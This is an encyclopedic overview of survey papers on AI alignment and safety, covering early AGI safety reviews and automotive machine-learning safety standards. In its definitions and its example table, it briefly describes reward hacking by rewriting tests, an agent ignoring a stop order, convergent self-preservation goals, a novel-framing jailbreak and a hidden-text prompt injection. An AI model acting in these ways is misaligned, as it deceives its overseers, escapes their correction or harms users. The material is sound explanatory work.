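# Survey papers on AI alignment and safety

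## What a survey of AI alignment and safety is

A survey paper, or review, organizes and assesses existing research rather than mainly reporting new experiments. Surveys of AI alignment and safety cover research on how artificial intelligence might go wrong and what people can do about it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what some person or group intends or values, although researchers use the word for several aims that can conflict, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether or not misalignment causes it. The two overlap, but a system that defrauds pensioners because its developer intends it to is aligned with the developer and still causes harm.

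Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote an extensive survey of the field in 2014, when the field was concerned with a kind of machine that nobody had yet built. Machine-learning researchers, AI companies and international panels have since written overviews too. These groups disagree about what the field includes, so each overview covers the field as its group defines it.

### What the writer of a survey does

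A survey must first select which work to cover. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) covers work on language models after their initial training, and only where game theory is useful for understanding it. It explicitly excludes governance and research on the models' inner workings, among other things. The team behind *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) said on LessWrong, an online forum, that they had drawn mainly on academic references and added some forum posts. The choice of sources matters because some of the field's early ideas circulated on forums for years before they appeared in a journal, and a survey that used only academic sources would miss them.

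The next step is to classify the research, usually with a taxonomy, a set of categories that divides up the field. A good taxonomy also groups related work that goes by different names. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) looked at research on whether an AI system would cooperate when its makers tried to correct it. One group had called this error-tolerant design, a later paper called it corrigibility, and DeepMind was studying a related problem as safe interruptibility. Someone searching for only one of these names would have missed the work under the other two.

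A survey should also evaluate the work it collects. ACM Computing Surveys, a journal that specializes in surveys, asks in its *Author Guidelines* for a perspective on the area and an evaluation of its trends. IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference, asks in its *Call For Papers (Survey Track)* for "a personal stance" and rules out papers that only string summaries together. Evaluation is hard when some parts of a field are more mature than others. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* acknowledges that its synthesis is looser for research on simulated societies, because that research mostly lacks the fairly strong mathematical guarantees found in research on learning people's preferences.

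Last, a survey points to gaps in the research. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a survey fails to do this, newcomers may conclude that a topic is finished and go elsewhere, even when the important questions are still open.

### Other papers that look like surveys

A systematic review is a survey whose writers state in advance how they will search for papers, select them and code them, so that others can repeat the work. The description "mainly academic references and some forum posts" is honest but too vague for a second team to arrive at the same list. Lin and colleagues counted surveys in computer science by taking every paper whose title contains a word such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy", which is a search anyone can repeat. It would still miss some of the best-known overviews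 of AI safety, whose titles use words such as "problems" or "challenges" instead.

A research agenda sets out the problems that a group thinks are worth working on. Everitt and colleagues kept their survey separate from the agendas of the time. The main difference is that a survey has to cover lines of work that look unpromising, which an agenda may ignore. IJCAI-ECAI also warns survey contributors against favoring their own research.

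Challenge papers closely resemble agendas. They list unsolved problems and the research questions each problem raises, and they usually have many authors.

A developer's plan is a document in which an AI company describes how it intends to keep its own systems safe. One common form is the frontier AI safety framework, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of protocols, typically in if-then form: if a system reaches a certain level of capability, the company will take certain measures. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A plan may cite as much literature as a survey, but the company has chosen that literature to explain its own decisions. Outsiders can later check the company's conduct against its plan, whereas they can hold a survey's writer only to accuracy.

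These categories overlap, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), shows. It has 42 authors and about 100 pages of main text, followed by a very long list of references. For each of 18 challenges it gives the motivation, background and related work, as a survey does, but the authors call it an agenda. They describe it as the most comprehensive treatment of its challenges to date, but also say that "we do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area".

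The last two statements are compatible because the paper was meant to cover the challenges fully, not the literature. It gives priority to challenges that are not speculative, are ready for research and bear on current or forthcoming models. It cites enough literature to help a newcomer start on one of more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation. It is therefore a challenge paper that also serves many of the purposes of a survey. If it doesn't mention a defense against some attack, the reader cannot infer that no such defense exists, though the same omission would be a fault in a survey of defenses.

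### Terms the surveys share

The oldest of these surveys concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Everitt and colleagues define AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks", while Bengio and colleagues require it to do so in all or almost all cognitive tasks. The second definition is much stricter. A system that writes software and proves theorems at an expert level but miscounts the objects in a photograph might meet the first definition and would be less likely to meet the second.

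Most recent surveys concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. For example, it learns that "stove" is much more likely than "moon" to follow "she put the kettle on the". Developers then train it further to follow instructions. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people usually compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward that the LLM learns to increase.

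Any such reward only approximates what the developers want. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what they want. For example, a coding assistant that is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests instead of writing a correct program.

Goal misgeneralization looks similar from outside but has a different cause. For example, a game-playing agent might train only on levels where a coin lies at the far right. If a new level has the coin in the middle, the agent may run past it to the right-hand wall, still skillfully dodging every obstacle. The reward was correct, since agents earned it by reaching the coin, but going right had earned exactly the same reward throughout training.

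Researchers often sort such failures into problems of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the task of specifying the right training objective, and the assistant that rewrites its tests is an example of failure at this task. Inner alignment is the task of getting the model to adopt that objective, which failed in the runner's case. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction between goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Real cases can be harder to sort. If a chatbot flatters its users, the people who rated its answers may have liked flattery, or they may have rewarded warmth and the model learned something slightly different. The chatbot's behavior alone may not be enough to tell which happened.

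The agent in the game also encountered a distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use differed from the training data. Such a shift often just makes a system less competent. For example, a system that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's scanner does worse with another's. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, so it can do more damage than a system that has only become less competent.

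Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A programmer with one afternoon to check 50,000 lines of AI-written code might have a second model mark the suspicious passages and read only those, but would then have to decide whether to trust the second model. Interpretability means both the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings and the methods that help them do so. Researchers studying a model that screens loan applications, for instance, might look for the internal signals that carry an applicant's postcode and test whether the model's decisions depend on them.

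A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may do so when a user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains it to an apprentice.

### How surveys reach their readers

Most of these works circulate first as preprints, papers that their authors post publicly before or without peer review. They usually appear on arXiv, a free online archive that since late 2025 has accepted computer science surveys only after peer review elsewhere. Authors can replace a preprint with a revised version, and arXiv keeps the old ones. This is useful in a fast-moving field, but two researchers who cite the same survey may have read rather different texts. Material also appears in different formats. For example, four of the researchers behind *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* published a 21-page paper in Chinese, Ji, Qiu and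 colleagues (2024), *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, in the proceedings of a national conference on computational linguistics.

The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* specializes in surveys. Its *Information and guidelines for reviewers* exclude papers devoted primarily to new technical results. Its guidelines for authors distinguish long surveys, which classify a literature, from short ones, which are closer to essays.

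The paper by Anwar and colleagues appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which takes papers of all kinds and varying lengths throughout the year. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, and TMLR makes the reviews public. Reviewers judge whether clear and convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. They have two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for anything longer, which is a short time to review 100 pages. Acceptance therefore gives some assurance that a survey's claims are sound, but less that it covers everything important. TMLR has a separate award, the Survey Certification, for an "exceptionally thorough or insightful survey". In January 2026 it went to two systematic reviews, one on evaluating explanations of AI systems and one on models that combine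 images with text.

Conferences publish shorter surveys. The IJCAI-ECAI 2026 survey track allowed seven pages of text and two of references, a limit that forces writers to choose what to cover. The preprint by Everitt and colleagues runs to about 20 pages before its references, nearly three times the limit for text. Submissions to the track carried their authors' names, because at least one author had to prove expertise with a CV. *On the Essence and Prospect*, a survey of methods for aligning large models, appeared in the proceedings of the same conference series in 2024.

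*International AI Safety Report 2026* belongs to a series that governments began after a summit in Britain in 2023. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A later draft went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, and to senior scientists and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers kept full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. The report received far more scrutiny than a journal gives, though some of the reviewers came from companies whose products it assesses.

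The table lists the main works of several kinds in order of date. It includes two early collections of problems that Anwar and colleagues built on, one by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) and one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021).

| Work | Kind | Authors' community | Organizing notion | Length before references, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) | Survey | AGI safety researchers | Risk from AGI | – |
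| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Challenge paper | Machine-learning researchers at companies and universities | Accidents in machine learning | – |
| Everitt and colleagues (2018) | Survey | AGI theorists at the Australian National University | AGI safety | About 20 pages |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Challenge paper | Machine-learning researchers | Machine-learning safety | – |
| *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) | Survey | Academic researchers, led from Peking University | Alignment | – |
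| Ji and colleagues (2024) | Survey, in Chinese | Part of the same group | Alignment | 21 pages with references |
| Anwar and colleagues (2024) | Challenge paper | 42 authors, mostly at universities | Assuring the alignment and safety of LLMs | About 100 pages |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | International scientific report | Over 100 contributing experts | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | 156 pages |

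## Literature reviews of AGI safety, 2014 to 2018

The first surveys of the field covered the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist. Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wrote *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013), which MIRI published as a technical report. Sotala presented it as the first comprehensive survey of its subject. The journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) went online in December 2014. In 2018, Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University published an updated survey.

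Sotala and Yampolskiy define AGI safety as the problem of ensuring that AGIs respect human values, or perhaps an idealized version of them. They mean very basic values. Nearly everyone would agree, for instance, that it would be bad if machines wiped out humanity or forcibly reprogrammed people's brains. They concentrate on machines that do harm even though their owners meant well, and mostly set aside deliberate misuse, such as a general using an obedient AGI to seize power. They also insist that a full solution has to cover nearly all AGIs, because even if one laboratory builds a safe machine, a careless competitor can still cause a catastrophe.

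The two teams draw on different sources. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite more than 300 works, including philosophy, economics, Isaac Asimov's robot stories, blog posts and unpublished manuscripts. They leave out most research on the ethics of existing machines because it dealt with narrow systems. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI co-wrote an earlier version of their survey, *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser), and LessWrong users commented on it. Everitt and colleagues rely more on machine-learning papers and on the research agendas that laboratories had begun to publish. They also discuss at length AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent.

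### Why study it early

Everitt and colleagues argue for studying AGI before anyone has built it, partly as a precaution. Just as a city may make its buildings earthquake-safe even if an earthquake is unlikely, people who might one day create AGI should find out beforehand how to control it. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already collected objections to this view. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann holds that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not devote to unlikely futures. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the subject an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from more immediate threats.

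Sotala and Yampolskiy justify studying AGI risk by comparing it to asteroid impacts. If an impact that threatens civilization happens once in 100,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is just under 0.1%, and people still consider prevention worth studying. They thought AGI was considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century. The comparison shows that AGI risk deserves some attention, but not how much. It also overlooks that astronomers know what an asteroid is and how it moves, whereas nobody in 2014 knew how an AGI would work, so early research might have been about the wrong kind of system. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that such research could show whole classes of design to be unsafe before anyone had invested much in them.

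The other reason is scientific interest. Everitt and colleagues find possible AGIs interesting as theoretical objects, and find it philosophically stimulating to ask how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. But an interesting model may not resemble anything engineers build. The review reports a version of this objection from the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that AGI need not be an agent with plans. AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process outperformed people, without any part of it pursuing a long-term goal. If so, theories about a single goal-driven agent might be of little use to developers. Everitt and colleagues answer that developers would be strongly tempted to turn tools into agents anyway, since an agent can take over more work.

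### Three families of response

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort proposals by whether the safeguard lies in society, is imposed on the machine from outside, or is built into it. They evaluate each group after describing it, so readers can compare their judgments with what happened later.

The societal proposals run from doing nothing to banning AGI. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a legal system that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding. Humanity could then live on its accumulated wealth, much as retired people keep theirs although younger people could join together and take it. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt this, citing Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because the wages they could earn no longer paid for their feed. They conclude that a society of humans and AGIs would need safe AGIs to enforce its laws,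 so research should aim to build them. They generally support regulation, mainly because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they can't say what form regulation should take. They dismiss proposals to give up all AGI research, since no society has permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

External constraints limit what a machine can do, whatever its goals. The best known is confinement, or "AI boxing", which keeps the AGI in a closed environment. Yampolskiy proposed asking a confined AGI only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, such as which of two possible cancer cures to investigate first. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Oxford suggested mixing in test questions with known answers, or leaving a tempting resource in a forbidden place to see whether the machine takes it. Sotala and Yampolskiy regard confinement as a useful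 first line of defense that would fail against a far more intelligent machine and might make its users complacent.

They were less impressed by another of Armstrong's ideas, a chain of supervision in which people check an AGI slightly more capable than themselves, which checks a slightly more capable one, and so on. They thought this replaced one hard problem with several. Yet researchers in scalable oversight now study similar chains, partly because nobody has found a way for people to directly check systems far more capable than themselves.

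Internal design covers the machine's own goals and motives. One such design, an oracle AI, would only answer questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected that people would stop checking its advice. They also expected that its owners would soon let it act, because in fields such as finance and war, waiting for a human decision means losing to faster competitors. This was a good prediction, as developers first sold language models as chatbots and then gave them tools to browse, write files and run programs.

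Their preferred long-term approach was value learning, in which a machine begins with many hypotheses about what people want and narrows them down from evidence. They admit that the evidence is hard to interpret. For example, a drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and it is unclear which desire the machine should serve.

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* rejected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as unworkable for AGI. Such a system tries to maximize its reward in any way it can, so it stays safe only while people can prevent it from earning reward in harmful ways. Rewards might also produce behavior that was correct in tests and wrong elsewhere. Both problems are familiar today, as reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. The survey's conclusion has held up less well, since developers adopted reinforcement learning anyway, including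 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But the success of reinforcement learning in weaker systems does not refute a conclusion about AGI.

The three families are harder to separate in present systems. Suppose a bank starts every conversation by instructing its chatbot never to reveal account numbers. The instruction comes from outside the model, like a box, but it works only because the model was trained to follow instructions. A filter that deletes account numbers from the chatbot's answers is a much clearer case of an external constraint, because it works even if the model ignores the instruction.

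### Intelligence and goals

Everitt and colleagues start from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment a computer could simulate, weighting each by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments therefore count more, and one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K in every case.

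The definition measures what matters for control, because if two agents have conflicting goals, the one with the much higher score will usually get its way. It doesn't depend on consciousness or resemblance to people. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues wrote that every existing AI was less intelligent than a human by this standard, since each could achieve goals only in a narrow domain such as board games or driving. AI systems are no longer so narrow. In ten days of November 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), they helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate theory of quantum gravity, among other results. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

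The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. A highly intelligent machine built to make paperclips, for example, would not necessarily abandon that goal for a more worthwhile one. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to David Hume, who argued that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. The thesis implies that developers cannot expect a system to acquire good goals simply by becoming more capable.

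The thesis concerns what is possible and gives no probabilities. This matters for language models because the text they learn their abilities from is also full of what people care about. A highly capable model whose goal is to make paperclips remains possible, but it is no longer obvious that a developer who neglected goals would end up with anything like it.

Whatever its end goal, an agent will usually do better if it improves itself, stays in operation, keeps its present goals and acquires more resources. These are convergent instrumental goals, an idea the review takes from Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the same argument against people who say a machine would have no motive to harm anyone, since a machine seeking computing power might break into other people's computers.

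Everitt and colleagues are more careful about the exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might change its goals so that it always honors contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. They also report a proof, by Everitt and others, that an agent will protect its goals if it judges possible futures by its current goals, foresees how changing itself would affect its behavior, and has goals that do not themselves favor the change. A chatbot that answers one question about train times may meet none of these conditions, while an agent that runs a shop for a month and can edit its own instructions comes closer to meeting them.

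### The problems that research agendas shared

By 2018 several groups had published lists of AGI problems, often under different names. Everitt and colleagues drew a figure with a box for each of nine agendas and lines between related problems. Two of the boxes are for MIRI, and the others are for the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind, groups at Oxford and the Australian National University, two groups at Berkeley, and "OpenAI et al.", the label for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues. For three of the groups, the reviewers had to infer an agenda from recent publications. Safe exploration and side effects appear in the Oxford, DeepMind and OpenAI lists, while secure enclaves, a kind of protected hardware, appear only in one of the Berkeley lists.

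From the figure they derive seven clusters. The examples in the last column are new and concern present systems.

| Cluster | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How do people give a system the right goals? | A support chatbot that earns reward for satisfied customers grants refunds nobody is owed |
| Reliability | Will it keep pursuing the goals it started with? | After hundreds of steps, an agent cleaning up a database begins to redesign it |
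| Corrigibility | Will it cooperate when people try to fix or stop it? | An agent told to stop halfway through a job finishes the job first |
| Security | Can it withstand adversaries? | A web page contains hidden text that tells a browsing agent to forward the user's email |
| Safe learning | Can it learn without disastrous mistakes? | An agent practicing on a company's live server deletes its records |
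| Intelligibility | Can people understand its decisions? | A model explains a refused loan but omits the factor that decided it |
| Societal consequences | What will it do to law, work, politics and war? | A firm stops hiring juniors and later has no seniors |

All seven questions still make sense, but some of the answers are out of date. On security, the review praises a method that could prove facts about the behavior of neural networks with 300 units, whereas a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers. The attacks the review covers are small changes to an input, such as altered pixels that make a program misread a picture. The hidden text in the table works differently, because it is an ordinary sentence that the agent reads correctly. The case fits equally well under value specification, since the agent has learned to follow instructions without learning whose instructions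 to follow.

Safe learning has changed too. A standard game-playing agent made about a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff, and one remedy was a second network that blocked dangerous moves. A language model does most of its learning from stored text, without taking actions that could cause such accidents. The risk returns when developers train agents by letting them act.

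The review's discussion of value specification has held up best. Its example of a badly chosen reward is a boat-racing program that went in circles and hit obstacles instead of winning. It describes one remedy, an early form of RLHF in which people compared short video clips of an agent's behavior instead of written answers. It also mentions having two systems debate so that a human judge can follow arguments too hard to work out alone.

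Most of the work that has faded is theory behind reliability, including work on logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot be used to assign odds to the fiftieth digit of π before anyone has calculated it. Researchers at MIRI produced an impressive theory of how to set such odds, but developers of language models have not needed it. AIXI-based designs have faded as well. In one of them, every reward lies between −1 and 0. The AIXI model counts death as 0, so an agent clever enough to find a way to destroy itself would do so before it became dangerous. This argument depends on an agent that explicitly calculates its future reward, which language models are not built to do.

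Everitt and colleagues wrote that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist. Britain and the United States have since set up government bodies that test advanced models.

### The forecasts and what followed

Everitt and colleagues report three surveys of expert opinion, which are now mainly of historical interest. Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose median estimate for the arrival of superhuman AGI was 2045. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a larger group and found a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace and colleagues received replies from 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for machines that do every task better than human workers was 2061. Asian respondents expected this more than 30 years earlier than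 North Americans did, which suggests that the answers reflected more than technical knowledge.

Later surveys gave earlier dates for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by people, traces the change. The median in Grace's survey was still about 2060 in 2022 but fell to 2047 a year later. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, and some heads of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. The dates depend heavily on the definition. In the survey with a median of 2047 for machines able to outperform people at every task, the median for the full automation of labor was 2116.

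Some experts still give late dates for AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median of 2050 from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it too, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An error over 18 months need not carry over to a date decades away, but it is a reason to suspect that 2050 is late.

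Sotala and Yampolskiy had warned against relying on any such date. They wrote that experts had been terrible at predicting AGI. Their advice was to respond to ignorance by widening the range of dates in both directions, and it has held up better than the median forecasts.

### What neither survey foresaw

Both surveys cover language only briefly. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat robust language understanding as one of the marks of AGI. Everitt and colleagues mention text networks in passing and report David Jilk's suggestion that systems with conceptual and linguistic ability would be a sign that AGI was near. Fluent language came early, in systems that were still poor at many other things.

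Language models changed the problem of explaining to a machine what people want. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss a machine that accepts the reasonable-sounding rule that it is no crime to painlessly kill someone, for the sake of some other good, if that person will die within a microsecond anyway. The worry was that the machine might redefine millennia as seconds. A language model has learned from millions of examples how people use the word "second", and can explain why the redefinition is a cheat. It may or may not act on that understanding, since, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, one can understand other people's values without sharing them. But they did not expect the understanding to come so soon, while systems were weak enough for developers to use it in training them.

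Both surveys also gave little thought to customers. Sotala and Yampolskiy picture a research team guarding one powerful machine, and fear that the machine will persuade its guards to let it out. Today's chatbots, by contrast, can each have millions of users, some of whom regularly try to persuade the model to drop its safeguards.

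## Surveys of machine-learning safety from dependable-systems engineering

Carmakers were already putting neural networks into vehicles when researchers were writing the first surveys of AGI safety. Engineers who specialize in dependable systems, such as flight controls and nuclear reactors, had to work out what evidence would justify using neural networks this way. Their surveys are mostly about components that make mistakes rather than machines that pursue the wrong goals.

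### Safety as engineers define it

Engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, as does *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI. Risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. A car can therefore count as safe even though cars of its type will sometimes kill people, as long as the risk stays below a level that regulators and the public accept.

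Engineers judge the risk for a stated operating domain, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes as the conditions under which a system should function safely. A shuttle bus might have approval for one route, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h and without snow. Snow is excluded because nobody has shown that the bus drives well in it, even if it does.

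*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) defines assurance as producing evidence that machine learning is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence has to cover the system's whole life, from data collection through use after deployment. Engineers assemble it into an assurance case, much like the safety cases that AI developers have begun to write for their own models.

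*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) treats safety as a property of a whole system and dependability as a property of a component. A learned component is dependable if it makes few errors in use. A car whose detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand may still be safe if its radar picks up the people the detector misses, and a car with a perfect detector is unsafe if its brakes fail. Despite its title, the survey mainly covers dependability.

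### The car-safety standards

The main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers list vehicle-level hazards, such as the vehicle braking hard on a motorway for no reason. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avert the harm, and set safety goals to match. They must then prevent or control any failure that would violate those goals, whether a random fault in a chip or a programmer's mistake.

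ISO 26262 concerns only harm from malfunctions. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when nothing malfunctions. For example, a car's camera, computer and software may all work as designed and still fail to recognize a person in a carnival costume. In ISO 21448's terms, the design weakness is a functional insufficiency and the costume is a triggering condition. Such weaknesses are especially relevant in machine learning, according to the standard. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself, but not cyberattacks. Engineers first test known hazardous scenarios, then estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones.

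Learned components fit these procedures badly because nobody can fully specify what they should do. In conventional software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. But no definition of a pedestrian's appearance is exact enough to program, so the training images serve as the specification, and the network may learn something other than what its designers meant. Mohseni and colleagues count this lack of a full specification as one of five gaps between engineering standards and machine learning. The other four are that nobody can fully inspect a large network's reasoning, test the network exhaustively, remove its remaining errors, or trust its own estimate of when it is wrong. They cite an analysis by Salay and colleagues that found about 40% of the software safety methods for cars do not apply to machine learning.

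Safety engineers often require coverage testing, in which the tests must run every branch of a program. A neural network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single photograph may run nearly all the code, but engineers would learn almost nothing from it about how the network will treat the next one.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It adds a life cycle for AI components, a model of how their errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on datasets and on monitoring after sale. It applies more widely than ISO 21448, which is for systems that must perceive their surroundings. For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

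The new document did not supply the missing specification. ISO considered detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly, so each project has to make its own argument that its AI is safe enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. The older standards do not do this for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Even if the public accepted, say, one death per billion kilometers, the number of pedestrians a detector may miss would depend on how often people step into the road, whether the misses come in consecutive frames and what the other sensors pick up. ISO has already marked both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 for revision.

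### Four ways to divide the subject

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) takes aircraft and car certification as its model. A manufacturer has to convince an authority before selling a product, and investigators have to be able to explain any unexpected behavior afterward. The survey therefore defines trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, and sorts 202 papers into verification, testing, attack and defense, and interpretability.

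Verification means proving that a network has some property. A common one is local robustness, which means that every image within a distance d of an image x gets the same label as x. Such proofs are hard because they have to allow for units switching on and off as the image varies. In a very common design, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. In a small example from the survey, the input (0, 1) gives one unit a sum of 1, which it passes on, and another a sum of −2, which becomes 0. A network of 300 units, the size that had impressed Everitt and colleagues, has up to 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

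Testing takes much less computation and works on large networks, but passing a thousand tests does not prove that a network will handle the next image correctly. Attacks, which search for small input changes that fool a network, can expose weaknesses but cannot prove that there are none.

Ashmore and colleagues instead follow a component through four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. For each stage they list the properties its products should have, the methods for achieving them and the open problems, which total 35. This suits a regulator, who can ask for evidence stage by stage. It also shows where research is thin. Most research effort has gone into the core process of learning a model, but 10 of the 11 open problems in data management are unrelated to that process.

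Mohseni and colleagues sort about 300 papers into three safety strategies. The first, inherently safe design, rules out errors in advance. The second improves performance and robustness to make errors rarer, and the third detects errors at run time before they do harm. The first category is looser than its name suggests because it includes after-the-fact explanations of complex models. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) had defined inherently safe design as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it, and warned that such explanations do not qualify because they are not the rule by which the model decides. Mohseni and colleagues concede that designers mostly use these explanations to improve networks, not to assess safety. Their treatment of run-time errors is also incomplete, since it mostly concerns detection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024)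 also covers how a system recovers after detecting an error.

Researchers from BMW, Volkswagen, Bosch and other companies helped write *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021). The survey starts from known weaknesses of neural networks, such as overconfidence and poor performance on unfamiliar data, and collects methods for addressing each. This is convenient for an engineer who has already found a defect, but less useful for finding new ones. Because most methods address only one weakness, Houben and colleagues conclude that the safety argument for a complex system will often need several methods.

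The four schemes put the same method in different places. Out-of-distribution detection, for instance, flags inputs that are unlike the training data.

| Survey | Divides the subject by | Where out-of-distribution detection appears |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Contribution to certification or explanation | Future challenges |
| Ashmore and colleagues | Stage of the life cycle | Deployment, as monitoring for distribution shift |
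| Mohseni and colleagues | Safety strategy | Run-time error detection |
| Houben and colleagues | Weakness of the network | Dataset optimization |

An engineer who wants a monitor for a moving car would probably not think of looking under datasets.

### A pedestrian in low sun

Suppose a car is driving toward a low winter sun, and its camera system fails to detect a woman crossing the road even though nothing is broken. ISO 21448 calls the detector's limitation a functional insufficiency and the low sun a triggering condition. Mohseni and colleagues would class the change in lighting as a covariate shift. The images differ from those in training, so p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), but the correct label for each image stays the same, so p_train(y|x) = p_use(y|x). Ashmore and colleagues' life cycle sets out the evidence that developers should have before they sell such a car.

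They would have started from the requirements for the whole vehicle. Its operating domain either includes driving into a low sun or excludes it. If the domain excludes it, the car needs a way to recognize that it has left the domain.

In data management, the images must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish operational inputs from those that result from failures or attacks. Low sun and a fly on the lens are operational, a cracked lens is a failure, and a pattern designed to fool the detector is an attack. The developers would have to show that their data include images of people against a low sun, at various distances and in various clothes, and not just people and low sun in separate images. If they simulated some of the glare, they would need evidence that it resembles real glare. They would also have to check the labels, because a person labeling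 a photograph with strong glare may overlook someone in the road, and the network would then learn that the road was empty.

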